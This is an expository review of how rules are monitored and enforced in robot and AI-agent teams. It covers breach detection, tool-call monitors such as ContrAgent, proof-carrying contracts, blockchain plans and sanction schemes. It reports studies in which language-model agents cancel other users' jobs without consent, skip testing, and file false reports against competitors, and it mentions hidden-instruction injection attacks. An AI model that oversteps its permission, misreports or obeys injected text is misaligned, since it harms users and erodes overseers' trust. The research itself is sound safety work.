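Robot 2 also had no lawful move, since every robot in the example moves at every step, but robot 3 could have gone to f, which was empty. Criado and Such say that they detect breaches and don't decide who is responsible for them. A breach like robot 2's may indicate a badly designed norm.

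They give two methods of reconstructing the unseen moves. The full method searches every combination of unseen moves and keeps the moves common to all the combinations that fit. It finds robot 3's breach but not robot 2's, and its running time grows exponentially. The approximate method considers each robot separately and also records a breach when all of a robot's possible moves were forbidden, so it finds both breaches.

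Criado and Such tested the approximate method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the share of breaches each monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Cameras only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |

Reconstruction with 60% of the corridors covered detected slightly more violations than cameras alone did with 80%. The method assumes that every action has a predictable result and that only the robots' actions change the state. These assumptions fit an office better than a hillside, where wind can push a drone out of its sector. The simulated robots also chose their moves at random, so the experiments don't show how well reconstruction would work against a robot that was trying to break the rule and could learn where the cameras were.

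More detection also means more alerts for whoever supervises the team. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. They built assistants for the supervisors of army units and small robot teams, and domain experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts unwanted. The army version limited alerts in part by waiting, for example, until a unit was 30 seconds late or 150 metres out of position. Such thresholds also hide smaller deviations, so a unit 140 metres out of position would not trigger an alert.

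### Do AI agents check each other's work?

Reconstructing events afterwards is of little use for finding out whether drone A checks on drone B, as clause 3 requires. A check changes nothing outside drone A, so there is no outside evidence of whether it happened. Agents built on language models are easier to study in this respect because their transcripts record what they looked at.

Srinivasan and colleagues used such transcripts to measure diffusion of responsibility in the teams that built the sepsis program. Another language model read every transcript and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it miss patients with sepsis, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Claude Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams than among single agents.

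Averaged over five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs did. After a regression controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant, so these behaviours could explain most of it.

This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random, but they only observed the behaviours, so something else could have caused both the missing tests and the poor results. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it looked for, even though it had to support every judgement with a quotation.

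The next table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the ordinary team's share of cases caught. The last column gives the single agent's lead over that team.

| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54 | 79 | 54 | 84 | 59 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 23 | 16 | 29 | 36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | 38 | 7 | 36 | 35 |
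| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 16 | 5 | 19 | 1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6 | −1 | 11 | 11 | 5 |

The safety lead helped largely by restoring testing and fixing. The document barely changed those behaviours and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Caution has a drawback, because a program can catch more sepsis cases by treating more healthy patients. The large gains for Mythos Preview therefore don't mean that its programs became that much better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

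The most interesting result for a contract like clause 3 is that giving agents an explicit duty to check others did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. In all three versions, no coder could finish a task until the reviewer approved it.

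The size of the gap is hard to predict. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles, with at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the hospital task but the smallest on this one, 3 points against 12 to 17 for the others. Diffusion of responsibility was visible in the transcripts again, but it explained much less of the difference. The safety target was also impossible to meet, because only 45 of the 90 test articles were genuine, so any full list of 50 contained at least 10% misinformation.

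In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the team's score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. The gaps were smaller with other models. All the agents were Claude models, so the results may not carry over to non-Claude models.

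### When each agent works for someone else

Unlike the coders, who shared a goal, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different user but drew on the same limited resource. The paper compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The table shows the results for two Claude models in three of the settings, where the team's agents could communicate.

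| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

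In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a joint food order or booking, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

Agents in the computing setting also shut down each other's work. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that together needed 288 million tokens, and the budget was 100 million. One of them, Rosa, had a job that would take 90 million, but she told her agent it could wait until Friday. Unless somebody stopped that job, most of the others would fail. Rosa's agent was the obvious one to do it, but the software let any agent cancel any job.

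Paliskara and colleagues counted how often agents stopped someone else's job without agreement or warning. GPT and Qwen models did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues used another language model to judge whether there had been consent and didn't check its judgements against people's.

Runs with such takeovers usually ended with a higher total value than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that cancels Rosa's job may well be doing what the group needs, and even what Rosa would accept, but it doesn't know that unless it asks.

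According to the cluster's written policy, the cancel command "stops ANY job on the cluster (there is no ownership check)". This describes what the command can do but leaves open who has the authority to use it. Some agents apparently treated the missing check as permission. A norm could have settled who had that authority, for instance by letting only a job's owner cancel it until the budget was nearly gone, and only a named coordinator after that.

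Most agents in large teams had the opposite problem and did nothing. In Sonnet 5 teams of four, 66% of the agents took at least one action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 82% in the smaller teams and 25% in the larger ones. Adding a team lead to the Claude teams improved results at every team size. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but the coordinator had only been asked to do its best for everyone.

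More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, agents could read shared patient notes. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages than with them. In 80% of the cases where the facts came in over several calls and a patient missed the deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent had every relevant fact by the end, but no agent acted on them in time.

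In the personal assistants, by contrast, the agent that placed the order often did so before seeing the user's request. Across four models, the request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent had it in view when placing the order in only 47 to 67%. In the rest, the message was still waiting. A system that logs messages as delivered would not have revealed the problem.

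### What carries over to robots

A drone that runs clause 3 from a timer will check its partner every 10 seconds, however many teammates it has. Nothing in the language-model experiments suggests that it would leave the checking to its teammates. It is more likely to fail as the helicopters did, by checking at the right time but being unable to interpret what it observes.

The experiments matter more if a language model decides what drone A looks at or what it does next. A model that detects that drone B's photographs are black could treat the camera as drone B's problem, as the coders did with faults outside their own part of the program. The reviewers are the closest match to drones with a duty to watch each other, and their results are a reason to doubt that assigning the duty is enough.

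There are also reasons to expect drones to do better. The coders had to weigh two goals that they couldn't both meet, but whether a position is inside sector 4 has a definite answer. Precise instructions also helped in the clinic. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before the call ended, Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator.

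The agents in *Worse Together* also had no joint commitment, so they had none of the monitoring duties that come with one. They are more like drones from different organisations sharing an airspace than like drones A and B.

A version of clause 3 for drones run by language models should therefore cover the response as well as the check. It could require drone A to open one of drone B's photographs every minute, to report a black one within 5 seconds, and to fly the missing strip itself unless the operator objects. The operator can test this by covering drone B's lens during a practice flight and timing the report.

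## How can a system block actions that break the contract?

A practice flight can show that drone A ignores black photographs, but it doesn't stop the drone from ignoring them on the next mission. Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, usually by putting a program between an agent's decision and its effect. If drone A's autopilot rejects every waypoint outside sector 3, the software that plans the search can't send the drone out of the sector, though a strong wind could still blow it out.

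### Why prohibitions are easier to enforce than duties

A program that examines every command can enforce a prohibition by refusing the command that would break it. If drone A must stay inside sector 3, the program refuses any command that would take it out. This doesn't work for a duty to report "eventually", because the drone could always report later, so there is no moment at which it breaks the duty. With a 5-second deadline, the drone breaks the duty when the time runs out, but the program still has no command to refuse, and blocking other actions won't produce the missing report.

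If an agent fails to perform a duty, the system can remind it, get the job done some other way, or penalise the agent afterwards. A designer can also rewrite the duty as a prohibition. For example, a duty to report becomes a ban on every other action until the agent has reported, and the system blocks those actions. That may work for office software, but a drone might have to climb over a mast before it finishes its report.

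Regimentation can go wrong with prohibitions too, because it stops an agent from breaking a rule even when the agent should. If drone A can avoid a rescue helicopter only by flying into sector 4, an autopilot that rejects waypoints there keeps the drone in the helicopter's path.

Refusing a command can also leave a vehicle in motion, whereas refusing a payment leaves the money where it was. If an autopilot refuses drone A's next waypoint, the drone is still flying at 15 metres per second under the previous command. The designer therefore has to decide what the drone does after each refusal, and existing methods differ in how much they help with this.

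### KAoS and the intruder on the pier

KAoS, the policy system that ran the simulated Mars crew's collective obligation, keeps a team's rules outside the robots' software. Each policy names an actor or a role, a type of action and a situation. An authorisation policy permits or forbids the action, and an obligation policy requires it or waives the requirement. Developers write the policies in OWL, a language for describing categories and the relations between them, so one policy can cover every case in a category. For example, the category "finished" includes "completed", "aborted" and "failed", and a single policy makes a robot report all three.

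A directory records each robot's abilities and current team. A software wrapper around each robot lets KAoS check actions before the robot takes them and enforce policies in the same way across different robot models. Because the policies are separate from the robots' software, people can add or change them during a mission, and they apply to a new team member as soon as it joins.

Policies can conflict. For example, one policy requires robots to acknowledge every request, which is pointless when a person is steering a robot and can see it move. Two narrower policies waive the acknowledgement for steering commands and for questions. KAoS detects such conflicts and resolves them if it can, in this case by giving the narrower policies higher priority. If it can't, it warns the person adding the new policy.

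The developers of KAoS demonstrated it on a cluttered pier, where two people and five robots had to catch an intruder. The commander, who couldn't see the pier directly, formed two teams by voice to guard the two escape routes. One team had two robots, one of which was the leader. The other had two robots led by the second person, the lieutenant. The fifth robot, the tBot, belonged to neither team. The commander also asked the team leaders to report once their teams were in position, and KAoS immediately turned this request into a new obligation.

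After a robot found the intruder, the lieutenant tried to use the tBot for the capture. The tBot was physically able to help, but KAoS blocked the attempt because the lieutenant was neither the tBot's leader nor above it in the chain of command. The lieutenant asked for permission, and the commander moved the tBot to the lieutenant's team. This gave the lieutenant the authority to direct the tBot, and the team caught the intruder.

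This single demonstration of a planned scenario shows that KAoS can enforce a chain of command on real robots, but not how often it would refuse orders it should accept. It also shows how a policy system can take over simple duties from a robot, such as automatically sending a message to whoever requested a trip when the robot's navigation fails. The robot must still do physical tasks itself, such as searching a pier.

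It is usually safe to block an outsider's order to start something. But suppose the lieutenant had seen the tBot rolling towards the water and ordered it to stop. KAoS would have blocked this order too, because the chain-of-command policies make no exception for stopping. The policies do let robots act on their own initiative, so the tBot could still have stopped if its sensors had detected the edge. A safer set of policies would let anyone on the mission stop a ground robot. For a drone, "stop" would have to mean hovering or landing.

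### Checking an AI agent's calls before they run

KAoS policies mostly concern who may do what in the current situation. Other rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, an agent may not issue a refund before someone has approved it. The refund request can look the same with or without an approval, so a program that examines one request at a time can't enforce the rule.

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, handles such rules for AI agents that act by calling tools. A contract's rules combine simple tests, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most 42 dollars", with the operators G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next action) and U (until). ContrAgent turns each rule into a monitor that tracks what the rule still requires. It checks each proposed call before the tool runs. If the call would break a rule,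 ContrAgent can block it, replace it with a safer one or refer it to a person. ContrAgent also tells the agent why.

A contract has one of three values during a session. FAIL means that the agent has broken it beyond repair, and IDLE means that the contract's assumptions about the agent's surroundings have failed for good. In all other cases the contract is ACTIVE. Suppose drone A's contract contains the rule

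G(deviation → F report)

which requires a report at some point after every check that shows drone B off course.

| What drone A does | Contract | Still owed |
|---|---|---|
| It checks drone B, which is in sector 4. | ACTIVE | nothing |
| It checks again, and drone B is in sector 5. | ACTIVE | a report |
| It photographs the next strip. | ACTIVE | a report |
| It reaches the end of its session, and ContrAgent reminds it. | ACTIVE | a report |
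| It still doesn't report, and the session closes. | FAIL | too late |

The contract stays ACTIVE while the operator knows nothing about drone B, possibly for most of an hour. ContrAgent can't block anything in the meantime, because none of drone A's actions makes a later report impossible.

If X replaces F, ContrAgent tells drone A to report immediately and rejects any other action it proposes. However, X refers to the next action, not to a time, so a drone that proposes nothing doesn't break the rule until the session ends. ContrAgent's software can also measure the seconds since an event, but it takes the time from the record of each event, so a silent agent could let a deadline pass without triggering a test.

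The main experiment used SOPBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The written procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
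| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The prompt and the second model also prevented most forbidden actions, but they blocked much of the agent's legitimate work. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, as expected, because its check doesn't depend on the agent's model.

The 98% may overstate how well the contracts work, though. When the researchers replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from many models on the same benchmark, the contracts detected only about 75% of them. They attribute nearly all the misses to rules the contracts didn't cover.

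The other three tests used recorded runs. In one, attackers had hidden instructions in emails and web pages to make agents misbehave. ContrAgent would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. But it took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real system wouldn't have. The replay also ended at the first blocked call, so it couldn't show what the agent would have tried next.

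An agent's response to a refusal matters most when the agent controls a vehicle. In the healthcare tasks, ContrAgent reduced the completion rate from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a refusal, although it was allowed to. A patient's booking can wait, but a drone is left without steering if its planning software stops planning after a refusal. For drone A, the designer should replace a forbidden waypoint with a command to hover instead of just blocking the call, which is ContrAgent's default. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool's result if it breaks an assumption, but by then the tool has already acted.

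### Requiring a proof for every action

A monitor like ContrAgent enforces whatever rules its designer wrote, but someone still has to show that following those rules keeps the system safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car. It is easy to define a crash, but hard to list every situation in which braking, accelerating or steering could lead to one. The paper proposes stating only which conditions must always hold, and making the agent prove that each action preserves them.

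The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only access to the outside world. The agent must submit a proof in a formal language with every tool call. The Airlock itself determines what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily and without trusting the agent.

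In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that the hotel is rated highly enough, so the Airlock blocks the booking. Later the agent reads an email telling it to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. In both cases the agent would have to prove something false, so the Airlock doesn't have to recognise the conflict of interest or the fraudulent email. Once the agent can prove that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the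 visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the fee to the family.

Proofs give the agent more freedom than simple rules would. A limit of 600 euros per night would also protect the budget, but it would forbid paying 900 euros for the first night and 500 for each of the other two, even though the total is only 1,900 euros.

The world can change while the agent looks for a proof. The Airlock therefore runs a controller of its own in the meantime, and the agent's proof must remain valid after up to n steps of this controller. Let v be what the agent saw, C the conditions of the contract, and D≤n(s, s′) mean that up to n controller steps can lead from state s to state s′. For all active states s and s′, the agent must prove

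(View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ D≤n(s, s′)) → the call is admissible in s′

A call is admissible if the model of the tool allows at least one outcome and every state that can occur during the call satisfies C. Without the first condition, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass, because it would have no outcomes that could break C.

Waiting changes a lot for a moving drone, though it usually changes nothing for a travel budget. Suppose drone A flies towards the sector boundary at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The contract requires it to always be able to stop before the boundary. The drone is 120 metres from the boundary and requests to fly straight on for 2 seconds. Each controller step lasts 1 second.

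If the call starts after 4 seconds, the drone is 60 metres from the boundary and ends the call 30 metres away, which is enough. If the call starts after 5 seconds, the drone ends it 15 metres away, which is too close. The agent can prove the call safe for n = 4 but not for n = 5, so a proof that takes 5 seconds to find and check is useless.

At each step, the controller waits if waiting one more step is safe. Otherwise, it corrects the situation in a way the contract provides, or ends the contract if there is none. In this example, it waits for 6 seconds and then brakes, and drone A stops 7.5 metres before the boundary.

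This method best answers the question of what a vehicle does after a refusal, because a contract is valid only if the controller can comply with it from every permitted state. A contract that only required drone A to stay inside the sector would fail this test, because a drone at full speed 5 metres from the boundary would satisfy it but be unable to stop in time. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computers within a budget B. The bill so far is b, the charges per unit of time are at most r, and shutting down takes at most time h. The contract requires b + rh ≤ B, so there is always enough money left to shut down. In the same way, a drone could keep enough battery charge to land.

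The guarantee holds at every instant, including during a call, whereas the monitor in Agent Contracts can stop only the next call. It also holds for any agent, even a malicious one, and a computer has checked the formal proofs. But it depends on the models covering everything that can happen, including changes from outside. The Airlock's controller has to wait while a call is running, so the model must already allow for a helicopter appearing during drone A's 2 seconds of flight. If the model allows a helicopter to appear anywhere at any time, drone A can't prove that any flight is safe and will never take off.

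The paper leaves practical tests to future work, including whether agents can find proofs quickly enough. It also covers only one agent under one contract. For now, the method seems better suited to decisions that can wait a few seconds than to steering.

### Working out what a component owes its neighbours

ContrAgent and the Airlock act while the system is running, whereas Damera and colleagues reject unsafe components before installation. Their warehouse robot lacks only its local controller, the program that chooses the robot's speed and turning rate. A language model supplies this program, and the question is which requirement the program must meet.

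The robot's controller must complete the mission and also satisfy the assumptions that other components make about it. The mission is to drive 12 metres, stay 0.40 metres away from a worker who crosses the route, and stop at a dock. The perception software, for example, assumes that the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view. The localisation software is accurate at rest only if the robot has turned no faster than 1.0 radian per second during the 2 seconds before stopping.

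These assumptions can be added to the mission by calculation. Let the whole system assume φ_A and guarantee φ_G, and let each existing component i assume αᵢ and guarantee γᵢ. The contract for the missing component is then

| It may assume | It must guarantee |
|---|---|
| φ_A, and for every i: αᵢ → γᵢ | φ_G and α₁, α₂, …, αₖ |

This is called the quotient of the system's contract by the contracts of its neighbours. It is the contract that leaves the designer the most freedom while still ensuring that the whole system works. If a neighbour's contract changes, the quotient can be recalculated.

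The controller can't observe everything in this contract, such as its true distance from the worker, so Damera and colleagues rewrite the contract in terms of the data the controller receives. To keep a true distance of 0.40 metres, the controller must allow 0.30 metres for perception errors and 0.04 for other tolerances. It must also allow for movement since the last observation, which may be 0.45 seconds old by the time the next command takes effect. In that time the robot can travel about 0.23 metres and the worker 0.68. The reported distance must therefore be at least 1.64 metres. A controller that stops at a reported 0.40 metres can still hit the worker, even though it satisfies the mission's wording.

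Damera and colleagues tested both requirements on sets of ready-made controller designs. The table shows how many designs met each requirement, and how many of those were unsafe when the other components performed as badly as their contracts allow.

| Test | Designs | Passed mission-only requirement | Of these, unsafe | Passed derived requirement | Of these, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 98 scenarios | 288 | 120 | 96 | 12 | 0 |
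| Full version, 482 scenarios | 384 | 112 | 88 | 12 | 0 |

The mission-only tests missed the unsafe designs because they replaced the neighbouring components with perfect ones. A perfect localisation program gives the right position however fast the robot has been turning, so more tests of the same kind wouldn't catch those designs either.

One controller, built to show this, turned at 1.2 radians per second and then stopped near the dock. It passed the mission-only tests in every scenario. In the full simulation, the localisation software lost accuracy after the turn, and in all 9 runs the robot reported that it had docked while it was 0.26 metres from the dock, beyond the 0.10-metre limit. The controller failed the derived requirement in every scenario because of the turn. A system whose contract ended the robot's authority on completion would have accepted the false report.

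The counts of unsafe designs overstate the danger from the language model. Under the mission-only requirement, its first choice from the menu was safe, and only 3 of 20 further choices were among the 88 unsafe designs. The first of these three kept the required distance from the worker in all 30 ordinary runs. The researchers then searched for difficult conditions within the components' contracts, and in those conditions this design came too close in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 metres. The design chosen under the derived requirement passed all 4 of its runs in those conditions. Four passes alone would be weak evidence, since a design that fails 6 times in 22 has a 28% chance of passing four in a row, but the chosen design also stayed at least 1.42 metres from the worker.

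The derived requirement rejects some safe designs. In the first version of the test, it accepted only 12 of the 24 safe designs. When perception could be 0.8 seconds old instead of 0.4, 12 designs were still safe, but it accepted none of them. The language model also failed to write a complete controller that passed under any requirement, so it had to choose from the menu.

Rejecting a design in advance can't strand a vehicle halfway through a manoeuvre, but it doesn't help if a component breaks its contract during operation, for example if a dirty lens raises the perception error above 0.30 metres. The robot in the study also had fixed code that braked when observations were missing or too old. Braking is sensible on a warehouse floor, but stopping would be wrong for an aeroplane.

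### Plans shared by machines that don't trust each other

All of these methods need someone to run the checking program. If drone A and the ground robot belong to rival companies, neither may want the other to run it. *Smart Contracts for Multiagent Plan Execution in Untrusted Cyber-physical Systems* (Shukla, Mohalik and Badrinath, 2018) proposes using a blockchain, a record of transactions that every participant has a copy of and nobody can secretly alter. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain.

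They identify four ways a machine can spoil a shared plan. It can fail to do its part, do it before the earlier steps are complete, do it when the conditions aren't right, or report that it has finished when it hasn't. Their example of the third is baking a cake without preheating the oven.

The smart contract stores each step with the steps that must come before it. For example, the ground robot might have to clear a landing zone before drone A drops supplies there and the ground robot then distributes them.

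| Stage | Steps that remain, each with what it is waiting for |
|---|---|
| Start | clear; drop (clear); distribute (drop) |
| Zone cleared | drop; distribute (drop) |
| Supplies dropped | distribute |

When a step is no longer waiting for anything, the contract starts it. It gets sensor data and tests whether the conditions for the step hold. It then requests the action, tests whether the action had the right effect, and marks the step as complete. If any test fails, the contract aborts the transaction. This prevents the contract from starting a step too early, and the permanent record shows which machine failed to do its part.

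But a blockchain can't observe a landing zone. It relies on an oracle, a service that brings outside data onto the blockchain. Shukla and colleagues use one that supplies a proof that nobody has tampered with the data since it left its source, but this doesn't show that the data is true. If the ground robot's camera points at the wrong field, the oracle will deliver an untampered picture of the wrong field. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* makes the same point about a hotel's booking confirmation, where authentication establishes who sent it but not whether the hotel will honour it. Everyone can therefore agree on the blockchain's record of who reported what, but they may still disagree about what happened. The published code uses a placeholder to simulate the physical actions, so it doesn't test the link between the blockchain and the physical world.

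A smart contract also can't stop a machine that controls its own motors. If drone A's owner wants to drop the supplies early and leave, the contract can keep the step from being marked complete and impose a penalty, but the drone can still drop them. Shukla and colleagues therefore use regimentation for the steps that only the contract can start, and rely on the penalty to deter other violations.

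Aborting a transaction gives limited protection because it leaves the blockchain's record unchanged but can't undo physical actions, such as dropping supplies. The oracle also answers with a delay, so people may walk into the drop zone after the camera takes its picture and before the drop. Such contracts are reasonable at points in a plan where every machine can wait safely, such as when the ground robot is parked and the drone is on its pad. A drone in the air should be able to avoid an obstacle without waiting for a blockchain.

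### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it checks | When | What has to be trusted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAoS policies | who may do what in a given situation | before a robot acts | the robots' wrappers, the team directory and the people who write policies | one demonstration with five real robots |
| ContrAgent | the order, number and content of an AI agent's tool calls | before each call and when its result arrives | accurate reports of events and a correct translation of the rules | one live test on simulated office tasks, three on recorded runs |
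| Proof-carrying contracts | every state that a call could cause, according to a model | before each call | the proof checker, the models, and the barrier around the agent | computer-checked proofs, no practical tests |
| Derived component contracts | whether a design fulfils the mission and its neighbours' assumptions | before installation | the neighbours' stated limits and the choice of test scenarios | a simulated warehouse robot |
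| Smart contracts for plans | the order, conditions and effects of steps | before and after each step | the sensors and the oracle | a design whose code leaves out the physical actions |

The methods can be combined, since they check different things. For the search mission, a designer could use derived contracts to choose drone A's flight software and KAoS-style policies to settle whose orders it accepts. The designer could also take from proof-carrying contracts the rule that the drone must always have enough room to brake and enough charge to land, even without requiring a proof of every manoeuvre. A smart contract would be worth using only if the machines had different owners.

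The program that refuses commands should run on the drone. If it ran on the operator's computer, drone A would have to send every command there for approval, and when a hill blocked the signal, the drone would either fly unchecked or be unable to steer. Placing the check next to the motors also fits commit-time authorization, which checks commands as late as possible.

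## Do reports and penalties make agents comply?

A program can block a forbidden command but not an omission, such as a check that drone A never makes. Duties therefore need enforcement after the fact. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) divides this enforcement into five roles. A detector notices behaviour that a norm covers. An evaluator judges whether the behaviour broke the norm and chooses a sanction, which an executor applies. A controller then checks whether the sanction had any effect, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions that don't work. The process starts only if someone notices the breach, and teammates often fail to do so.

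### A sanction for skipped checks

Yan and colleagues wrote a language called NPL(s), which keeps norms and sanctions in separate rules. A norm creates an obligation with four parts: the agent that owes it, a condition under which it stays in force, the required result and a deadline. The norm can also name a sanction rule for the program to consult if the agent fails. In this language, drone A's duty to check drone B might look like this:

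```
norm n1: check_due(drone_b)
  -> obligation(drone_a, flying(drone_b), checked(drone_b), '10 seconds')
  if unfulfilled: sr1(drone_a) .

sanction-rule sr1(D): missed_checks(D,N) & N > 2 & not avoiding_collision(D)
  -> sanction(D, fixed_route) .
```

Suppose a check falls due at 13:10:00 and drone A doesn't make it. At 13:10:10 the obligation becomes unfulfilled, and the program applies the sanction rule. If drone A has now missed three checks and isn't avoiding a collision, it loses the right to choose its own route and must fly one the operator sets. But if drone B lands at 13:10:05, the obligation becomes inactive and no sanction follows.

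Because the rules are separate, a designer can use the same sanction for several norms, or add an exception to the sanction without rewriting the duty. But NPL(s) only records that a sanction is due, and another program has to carry it out. A second norm could oblige the operator's console to load the fixed route within 5 seconds, with a sanction for the console if it fails. Such a chain of norms has to end in a component that the designer trusts to act.

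Yan and colleagues applied the language to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt, where the sanctions are closer to repairs than to punishments. If a valve fills bottles incorrectly too often, the agent in charge of it corrects its estimate of the flow rate. After three failures in a row, that agent orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant stops sending orders to the filling station or calls a person to repair it. This approach would suit a drone that skips checks because its processor is overloaded. Yan and colleagues programmed the agents but omitted the controller and the legislator, and they left the trial on the real plant to future work, so the case study can't show whether the sanctions improve anything.

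### Reporting a competitor

The agents that impose sanctions in the yogurt plant gain nothing from them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) uses three simulated environments to study what happens when agents can report their competitors.

| Environment | Task | Reward | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | advertise an assigned product in public posts | votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising rules |
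| Chatbots | answer the same request as a rival | winning a vote of 5 simulated users | OpenAI's policies |
| Fishing | catch fish in a shared lake | fish caught | the UN's code for responsible fisheries |

Half the agents in each population were "good" and half were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt trained some of the bad agents on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to the three tasks, and prompted others to win at all costs, in some versions with hints or instructions to misuse reports. Any agent could report any other, and in the simplest version the platform immediately removed every reported agent.

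As expected, the trained bad agents broke more norms than the good ones. They also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. As a result, the marketing and chatbot platforms removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the trained bad agents mostly reported truthfully, probably because a rival that overfishes reduces everyone else's catch. The prompted agents were less selective and filed so many false reports that most of the agents in the fishing environment were removed within three rounds.

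Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling a report. For each method, they plotted the share of violators it removed against the share of compliant agents it removed by mistake, and summarised the curve as a score. A score of 1 is no better than random removal. A score of 2 means the method removed on average about twice as many violators as random removal would when removing the same share of compliant agents. The table gives each method's scores with trained bad agents and its lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and bad agent.

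| Method | Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Remove the reported agent. | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Have a small language model check the report first. | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | Check it, and remove the reporter if it seems false. | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Check it only if the reporters are reliable enough. | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
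| EscRepVote | Do the same, with growing penalties for false reports. | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

When both removed the same share of violators, the best method removed half as many compliant agents as the naive one. Backfire did very well against agents that filed many false reports, because it removed the author of every rejected report. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake or whose correct report the small model rejected. With aggressively prompted marketing agents, Backfire removed about as many violators as EscRepVote but roughly twice as many compliant agents.

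### How the reliability score works

Under EscRepVote, a reporter with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has the reliability score

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. The platform checks an agent once the scores of everyone who has reported it add up to at least 2/3. RepVote uses the same formula with f in place of the last term, so every false report counts the same.

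Suppose drone A has filed four correct reports and then starts to file false ones.

| False reports | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote | Correct reports needed for 2/3 under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 36 |

Under EscRepVote, a single new report from drone A no longer triggers a check after the drone has made one false report. Under RepVote, this happens only after three false reports, and the drone can mix true and false reports indefinitely. In 300 reports, it could include 100 false ones under RepVote and still end with a score of 2/3, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

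The growing penalty has a drawback for long missions, because honest mistakes add up too. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the score of any agent that files a fixed share of false reports, however small, eventually falls to zero. An honest drone that is wrong once in 20 reports would have a score below 2/3 by its 120th report. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, probably too few for this to matter. A designer could avoid the problem by letting old mistakes expire.

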